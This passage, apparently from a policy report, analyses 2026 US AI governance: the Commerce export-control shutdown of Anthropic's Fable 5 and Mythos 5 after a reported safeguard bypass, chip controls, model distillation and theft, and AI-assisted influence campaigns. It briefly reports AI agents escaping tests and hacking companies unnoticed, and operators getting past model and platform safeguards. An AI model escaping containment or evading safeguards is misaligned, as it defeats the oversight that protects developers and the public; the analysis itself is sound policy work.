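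The order's clause against licensing is only a partial reply, because it limits what officials may do under that section but not under their other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. A developer considering skipping a review now has to allow for similar treatment. Suppose that skipping a 30-day review carried a one-in-four chance of a 120-day ban. The expected delay would be 30 days either way, and a cautious company would choose the review. Legally voluntary tests could then be nearly compulsory for companies that fear the government but do little to restrain others.

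Large developers may not mind the arrangement. Just Security argues that they can use it to shut out competitors, since they help to design the rules and to choose who gets early access. Small developers can't comply with rules they haven't seen, and Semafor reports that people in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer.

The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to do well on them. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the way officials choose trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the order partly because it would replace deals made case by case through back channels. By keeping the whole framework secret, the administration gave up much of that benefit.

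### Does testing give the government hacking tools?

A model that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system can help the NSA spy as well as defend. Under the order, the government can have such a model up to 30 days before the companies whose software the model can break into, and CAISI often receives versions without the usual safeguards. The order neither requires agencies to report every flaw they find nor forbids them from exploiting flaws. *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, from the free-market think tank CEI, argues that the government is not a neutral judge of AI safety because it also buys AI and uses it for military purposes.

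Supporters can reply that testers have to handle dangerous abilities to measure them, and that early access also helps defenders. The Treasury's clearinghouse can distribute patches in the months before open models catch up, which makes those models less useful to criminals and foreign spies. The order also lets developers share a model on condition that the government protects it and limits its use.

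Those conditions offer some protection, but a developer negotiating with its own government may not get strict ones, and the public can't check them. Requiring agencies to report the flaws they find to the software's makers, and to record any exceptions for Congress, would address more of the objection without lengthening the review.

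## What happened when the US government cut off access to two AI models?

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026 cut off users worldwide from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. The US government had never used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A short suspension was defensible while officials checked a warning they couldn't yet judge. But the directive affected far more people than the warning justified, and the department gave the public no evidence for it.

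### From the letter to the reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems. In a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

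Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About 24 hours of tense calls followed, which the government and Anthropic describe differently. David Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

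Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before the company could supply either model to any destination abroad or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone that night and left its older models running.

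Talks at the Commerce Department began on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees without a licence. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

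Lutnick's announcement attached no formal conditions, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic had, however, made several commitments:

- It added a safeguard that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.
- It will give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
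- It will quickly tell officials about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

These are promises, not the terms of a licence. The department's main way to enforce them would be to send another letter.

### What the law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers American export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS usually publishes a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's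 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Sharing controlled source code within the United States can count as an export. If an engineer in California shows it to a French colleague in the same office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to France, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are permanent residents of the United States.

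It is much less clear whether someone who uses a hosted model receives an export. The model runs on the company's servers, and the user gets answers but never the weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling.

| What counts as the export | Whom the control reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
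| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain them | The letter named the models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

The directive depended on the broadest reading of the export rules, which has the weakest support. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies still rely on those opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. House members presumably thought BIS lacked that power.

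The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, and so gradually gives away the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the article argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answers a controlled release. The analogy is good but not decisive, since machines can do distillation on a large scale.

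The letter's restrictions were also broader than its legal grounds. One of the two powers it cited concerns military intelligence agencies in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the licence requirement applied equally to a Canadian lawyer. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

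### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the directive applied to them. Legion asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers and that American sanctions law protects the model as "informational material", a category that includes books and films.

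Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". This seems overstated, because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days before the shutdown and Anthropic's older models still worked. But Legion's legal argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and there is no public report of a ruling. Courts often dismiss a case once the order it challenges is no longer in force, so the court may never decide whether using a hosted model is an export. Anthropic had the most to gain from a ruling but did not join the suit. It had strong reasons to negotiate instead, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Bove points out, open hostility with the administration could have put that sale at risk.

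### What risk did the directive reduce?

Officials feared that hostile states would get past Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. That fear was reasonable in general, since Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview for the same reason. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said that when companies describe their product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

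The weakness Amazon reported appears to have been minor. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce Amazon's results. If so, China could already do everything in the report without the models that were shut down. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who saw Amazon's findings, also described them as defensive work, not mass exploitation. The government may have worried that one gap meant there were others. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions a reported case of a Chinese group gaining access. That would be a stronger reason to act, but Lutnick's letter gave no details of any such case.

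Suspending a model can still make sense while nobody knows how serious a weakness is. If a serious weakness would cause $1 billion of damage a day and a shutdown would cost $50 million a day, the shutdown is worth its cost when the chance of a serious weakness exceeds 5%. Officials might reasonably have put the chance above 5% on the first evening. Evidence that other public models could do the same things should have lowered that estimate sharply, so the second week of the suspension is much harder to defend than the first weekend.

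### Did the government show its evidence?

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had tested the model, whether rival models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

At a July hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law didn't require them to. Anthropic reports that CAISI has since tested both the old and the new safeguards and considers them extraordinarily strong. The old safeguards may still have had a gap, but CAISI's reported view makes the case for a worldwide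 shutdown less clear.

Keeping the weakness secret was sensible before Anthropic fixed it, because attackers could have used the details. But that risk did not justify withholding written evidence from Anthropic, which had to make the fix, or from members of Congress, who had offered to meet in a classified setting.

Without evidence, many people suspected revenge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled the blacklisting unlawful, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). In a related case, a divided appeals court panel let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models, and the company has asked the court to reconsider, according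 to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Neither case concerned the June directive. The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that its worry about hacking was genuine. DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed, and made the model generally available about two weeks later. Fear of hacking and hostility to Anthropic could both have contributed to the directive.

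### What the shutdown cost

Cyber defenders had the most to lose from the cutoff. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. If defenders' head start over attackers is the four to seven months that AISI estimated, an 18-day interruption used up 8% to 15% of it. Organisations on the 26 June list lost access for 14 days.

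Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the directive. Its organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, feared the directive would set a precedent that discouraged companies from building defensive tools. Fable 5's new safeguard also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before and passes them to an older model, so the restored tool is less useful to some defenders.

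Allies lost access without warning. Britain's AISI was testing the models when the directive cut off access, which stopped work that might have found more weaknesses. Fortune (2026) called European companies "collateral damage". Limits on allies' access to the most powerful models continued after 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The administration also runs a programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, said the directive showed that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to the government's decision-makers (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)).

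The damage to America's lead was probably small, because Anthropic could keep doing research with other models and its American competitors carried on as before. The standard behind the directive would matter much more if the government applied it to every AI company. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no company can make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass, so recalling a model over one narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Reddie (2026) agrees in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that perfect safeguards are unattainable. A workable rule has to take into account how much harm each weakness makes possible.

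### Narrower remedies

The government had several less drastic options.

| Measure | What it would have preserved | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Fable 5 only | Vetted defenders' access to Mythos 5 | The public still loses Fable 5 |
| Exempt Anthropic's staff and allied testers | The work of people who could study and fix the weakness | Some risk from insiders |
| Send all security-related requests to an older model | Most ordinary uses of Fable 5 | Programmers lose some legitimate help |
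| Set a deadline of a few days for a repair | Everyone's access | The weakness stays open in the meantime |

A ban limited to China, Russia and similar countries would have fitted the law better, but users can disguise where they are. The first two measures look clearly better than what the department did, because the reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic already knew who its Mythos partners were. Lutnick's second letter came two weeks late but adopted much of both measures.

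The choice between the other two depends on what happened in the hours before the letter. If Anthropic refused any repair, as Sacks says, officials had some reason to compel it to act. But a few hours of calls is very little time to examine a technical claim, and a written deadline would have shown whether the company was unwilling.

### Would a permanent agency do better?

Mayer Brown suggests a modest change within existing law. BIS could publish the technical features that make a model a concern and put such models in a temporary control category. Developers would then know the threshold in advance, and it would apply to all of them. The change would not settle whether remote access counts as an export.

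Rasser goes further and proposes that Congress create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, enough money and staff, protection against capture, and eventually an agreement with allies to accept each other's tests. The agency would match its remedy to the danger. In a case like June's, it might first spend two days confirming the report, then order the company to block the affected uses, then limit the model to vetted users if that failed, and suspend it only as a last step.

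The agency would need a measure of severity to choose between those steps. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skilled work it still requires, and how easily others could find it. The June weakness would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. An agency could use these criteria, but it would have to do its own scoring because the companies that wrote them would benefit from low scores.

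The idea has unexpected supporters. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the government to be able to block dangerous models after outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. In July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked a company (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)).

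Critics expect that industry would capture such an agency or presidents would politicise it. Rasser replies that this already happens under the present system, in which one company's unverified claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown within a day. This shows that the present system is bad, but not that an agency would be better. Courts would find it harder to restrain a captured agency with clear legal power to stop releases than an official stretching an export law, so the agency could do more damage.

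Recent experience supports the critics' concern. The administration has cut the staff of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, by a third and removed leaders of the NSA for political reasons, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Both agencies have duties set out in law, but this did not protect them. The Brennan Center still wants Congress to act, because only Congress can create and fund an independent authority. Short deadlines, written reasons and fast court review would probably protect developers better than formal independence, because they would let a company challenge a bad decision within days, whoever ran the agency.

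Until Congress passes such a law, BIS can send the same kind of letter again. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now know BIS has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process.

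## Do chip export controls and protection against copying buy time for safety?

American export controls have left China with far less AI computing power than the United States, which has probably slowed Chinese developers, although copying makes up some of the loss. It is more doubtful that the controls have made AI safer. Nothing obliges American companies to use a longer lead to work on safety, and there is little public evidence that they have done so.

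In theory, a leading country that slows its rival can be more careful without falling behind. If export controls cut the rival's pace by 20%, the leader could stop for a fifth of the time, about 2.4 months a year, and keep the same lead. Preventing copying has a similar effect if the rival makes part of its progress that way. The argument holds only if the controls keep chips from the rival, the shortage slows its models, copying doesn't make up the difference, and the leader uses the time well.

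### What the United States restricts

The Commerce Department has changed direction several times since it first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| Late 2023 | Tighter technical limits; licences also needed for Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, covering chip exports worldwide |
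| April 2025 | Licences needed for Nvidia's H20 chip |
| May 2025 | Department stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements |
| July 2025 | Department lifts the H20 restriction |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | New controls on overseas data centres |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the earlier limits. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay against the controls, the chip is mainly used to run models after training. Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025. When the United States allowed sales again in July, China restricted imports of the chip.

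In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule offered large clusters of chips and the best American models to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration dropped it just as most of its requirements were due to begin. The older rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad stayed in place, but Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that officials had to remind exporters of it in May 2026.

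President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Until then, BIS had refused such sales by default. The rule in the Federal Register limits China to half as many of a given chip as American customers receive, and requires buyers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026.

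Chinese companies that couldn't import chips could still rent them in other countries, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called "a path of least resistance". The November rule addresses this by restricting sales to data centres that serve companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that research firm's findings, adds that the rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. Suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut customers off.

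The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22, would give controls on remote access a clearer legal basis. The administration is divided over chip sales. It announced the November rule the same week Trump was due to visit China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

### How much computing power does China have?

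Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 14%, mainly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimates China's share at about 14%, the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100s (a powerful chip from 2022) out of about 20 million worldwide.

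Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as missing or diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. A second method, based on the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each one sells, gave about 700,000. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because the first method assumes that investigators detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the diverted chips.

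Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion of servers, but in the indictment prosecutors explicitly traced only $510 million worth to China.

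Export controls can slow buyers even when smugglers evade them, because smuggled chips may cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. But legal sales could matter more than smuggling. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so legally selling a million H200s would add more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

China's best models are only three to eight months behind America's, even though the United States has received 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 and China about 10%. This seven-to-one ratio overstates the advantage of any single American developer, because rival companies share the total and use much of it to serve customers. Export controls also account for only part of the ratio, since heavy American investment contributed to it.

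The Cairo Review cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as evidence that Chinese companies could build advanced AI despite the controls. That is true, but it doesn't show how much sooner they would have done so with more chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that with unlimited computing power DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor". Anthropic supports the controls and competes with DeepSeek, so Clark isn't neutral, but his reasoning is sound. Nobody has measured how large the lead would be if the controls had never existed.

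### Have controls hastened China's own chips?

A common objection is that the controls push China to replace American chips sooner. When Nvidia is banned from selling in China, its Chinese competitor Huawei gets customers it might otherwise lose, and money to improve its chips.

Huawei still produces little AI computing power. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. David Feith, arguing for controls in a publication from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much as the United States in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

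These figures suggest that controls on equipment and memory hold Huawei back more than the ban on Nvidia's chips helps it. China could still replace foreign chips faster in the 2030s, since new factories and suppliers take years to develop, but selling it more chips may not prevent that. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the H200 policy did not appear to be changing China's push for its own technology, and China's restrictions on the H20 suggest the same. Chip controls therefore probably buy only limited time, whatever the United States decides about any one product.

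The Cairo Review also blames the controls for Chinese restrictions on critical minerals, a greater risk of conflict over Taiwan, and blocked progress towards international safety rules. Its estimate that they have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars is hard to check. Greater hostility, however, could cancel out the safety benefit of a longer lead. In the 2013 racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest safety level the leader can choose is its advantage divided by the enmity between the teams. If controls raised the advantage from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.6 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.33 to 0.30 despite its larger advantage.

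### Distillation and theft

Copying can undo some of the effect of chip controls, because a developer that learns from a finished model needs less research and computing power of its own. Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, explained the main forms of copying to a Senate committee in April (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

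Distillation supplies training data, so it can speed up or replace some stages of development, but it can't reproduce a whole model. A thief who steals the weights gets all of the model's capabilities and doesn't need the expert team, the months of work or the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars that went into developing it. The thief can also modify the model freely. The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, which makes them difficult but not impossible to steal. A valuable research idea may fit in one sentence, so an employee can remember it and share it outside the company.

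Spies and criminals have already stolen AI secrets, although none of Toner's examples involved a frontier model's weights. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google employee, of taking large amounts of confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

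A government that steals weights to strengthen its armed forces is clearly engaging in foreign interference. Commercial distillation is less clear, because it counts as interference only if a state is behind it. American agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), but that doesn't mean the government directed the campaign. Yusuf Mahmood urged early action in testimony to a House committee, arguing that these methods tend to escalate and could eventually involve substantial support from China's security services. Governments can protect the models before settling the question, because the same defences work against both companies and spies.

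### The accusations of 2026

In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers. The figures cover different periods, so the last column gives a rough daily average.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
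|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying exchanges from resellers and MiniMax of gathering them through a shell company. Anthropic says Alibaba used the exchanges it collected to train three versions of its Qwen models.

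Some of the increase since February may reflect better detection. The number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek for two weeks in July is about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February. But DeepSeek had released V4 by April, so the July exchanges can't explain how good that model was. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and warns against assuming that their progress depends only on theft.

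Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One request came from a user with probable links to the Chinese military and included footage from cameras outside military sites in Chengdu. If that account is right, copying Claude exposed Chinese secrets to an American company.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

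China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, defended distillation as a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba did not respond to Chen and Zhang's request for comment. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that Beijing made a similar accusation against American companies in July.

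Tian is right that distillation is common. Google uses it to make smaller versions of its own models, and academics use it in research. But this doesn't address the allegations about false identities and stolen payment cards. By contrast, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

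The Ding case and the server indictment concern stolen documents and diverted hardware, not distillation. American developers regard distillation by competitors as a breach of their terms of service, but those terms give them little leverage against a company in another country. In April the White House promised to share information about the practice and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren doubted that this would frighten any Chinese laboratory (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

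### Can developers prevent copying?

Technical defences look more promising than legal threats. Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. The safeguards blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, although some customers had to update their software. These are the company's own early results, and distillers have adapted to earlier safeguards.

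One company's defences can also send copiers to less protected models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's top model because their safeguards were weaker. Protection therefore depends on the least protected model worth copying. American companies share some information about these campaigns, but Toner says their lawyers advise them to limit it for fear of antitrust cases. The Justice Department could remove that obstacle with clear guidance, which would barely slow anyone's AI development.

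Copying also creates a safety problem. Anthropic's research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't transfer with these abilities. Preventing copying would therefore make misuse harder even if American companies spent none of the extra time on safety.

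### Why both sides want secure laboratories

People who want speed and people who want caution most often agree on securing AI laboratories, because the theft of model weights would erase the leader's advantage and give a dangerous model to someone who could remove its safeguards. Toner told the Senate that security is as central to American competitiveness as rapid innovation. A 2024 RAND study, which Toner cites, found many security improvements that companies could make immediately and others that would need large investments over several years.

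Security restrictions slow research when researchers need permission to use a model or can't discuss an idea with colleagues. If they slowed it by 5%, the leader would lose about 0.6 months of its lead each year. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, the restrictions would be worth it if they reduced the yearly chance of theft by more than ten percentage points. For a three-month lead, the reduction would have to be more than twenty points. This calculation leaves out the danger of an unguarded copy, and that danger strengthens the case for security.

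To protect seriously against insiders, companies need to vet and monitor staff, which state employment laws may discourage. American laboratories depend heavily on foreign researchers, so excluding whole nationalities could slow American research and send some of its best people to competitors. Toner instead wants companies to identify the individuals who shouldn't have access to the most sensitive secrets.

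Companies could also use security as an excuse for secrecy. Outsiders need to know what a model can do, what goals its developer trains it to pursue, why the developer considers it safe, and how much of the company's own research AI has taken over. Toner points out that this information overlaps very little with the designs and training methods a rival would want to steal. Companies could give the most sensitive test results only to the government, or let an auditor examine them on site.

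### Has the time gone to safety?

The government's pre-release reviews and Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model have used up some of the American lead in AI for the sake of caution. But it is hard to show that chip controls made either decision possible. Officials have more often tried to protect the lead than to use it for safety. Trump rejected the first version of the testing order to protect the lead, and the conditions on H200 sales protect American customers' supply of chips without requiring anything from those customers in return.

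A longer lead has not prevented serious lapses. The economist Kenneth Rogoff notes in *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (Pearls and Irritations) that when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the breach went unnoticed for days. He also argues that if China can copy every American breakthrough, racing gives the United States no lasting advantage, and both countries need an agreement instead.

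One company can't safely use the national lead to slow down while its American competitors carry on, but a rule could let all frontier developers slow down together. If controls slowed China by 20%, a review that delayed every American frontier model by 30 days would shorten the lead once, by a month, and the controls would restore that month within five months.

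## What can governments do early about foreign political interference that uses AI?

Governments can expose fake material quickly, share intelligence with election officials, and press AI companies to stop their chatbots from repeating unconfirmed claims. None of these measures would slow frontier AI development. The United States still cut back its work on exposing fakes and sharing intelligence in 2025, partly in the name of free speech. AI made foreign influence operations cheaper in the November 2026 midterm elections, but there is no public evidence that they changed a result.

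### What AI changes at each stage

AI mostly speeds up work that influence operations were already doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that operators add AI to their existing methods and increasingly use models from several companies.

Some operators use AI to plan influence campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of banned accounts whose users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The users had ChatGPT draft and polish reports on how to reach new audiences through Facebook's groups, advertising and recommendations, and on keeping spare accounts in case Facebook closed some. They planned to choose their audiences by testing which topics and formats worked. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students,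 mothers and clerks.

AI saves the most labour in producing material. An operator can generate batches of comments in several languages, or keep making small changes to a post until it gets past a platform's filters. But people still do much of the work. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. ChatGPT had written posts that sent readers to the institute's website, but it had not written the website's articles, some of which were copied academic work, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

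AI helps less with spreading the material, because an operation needs real people to pass it on. The Chinese users asked ChatGPT for code to log in to many accounts automatically, but most of their posts drew little or no response. Iranian operators did better by inventing seven Western journalists and getting nearly 100 articles published under those names (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026)). OpenAI found that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did (NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026)).

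The newest stage comes after publication, when chatbots find the planted material and repeat it in their own answers.

### The Talarico video

Early voting in Texas began on 19 October 2026. The next day, an account created in September posted two videos on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual abuse. In one of them, a supposed former student spoke directly to the camera. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the claim spread:

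1. A network of 15 automated accounts shared the post immediately.
2. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. They had spread the same network's stories before.
3. Other accounts pushed those posts into replies to politicians and journalists.
4. Within 24 hours, one video had about 857,000 views.
5. By late on the second day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

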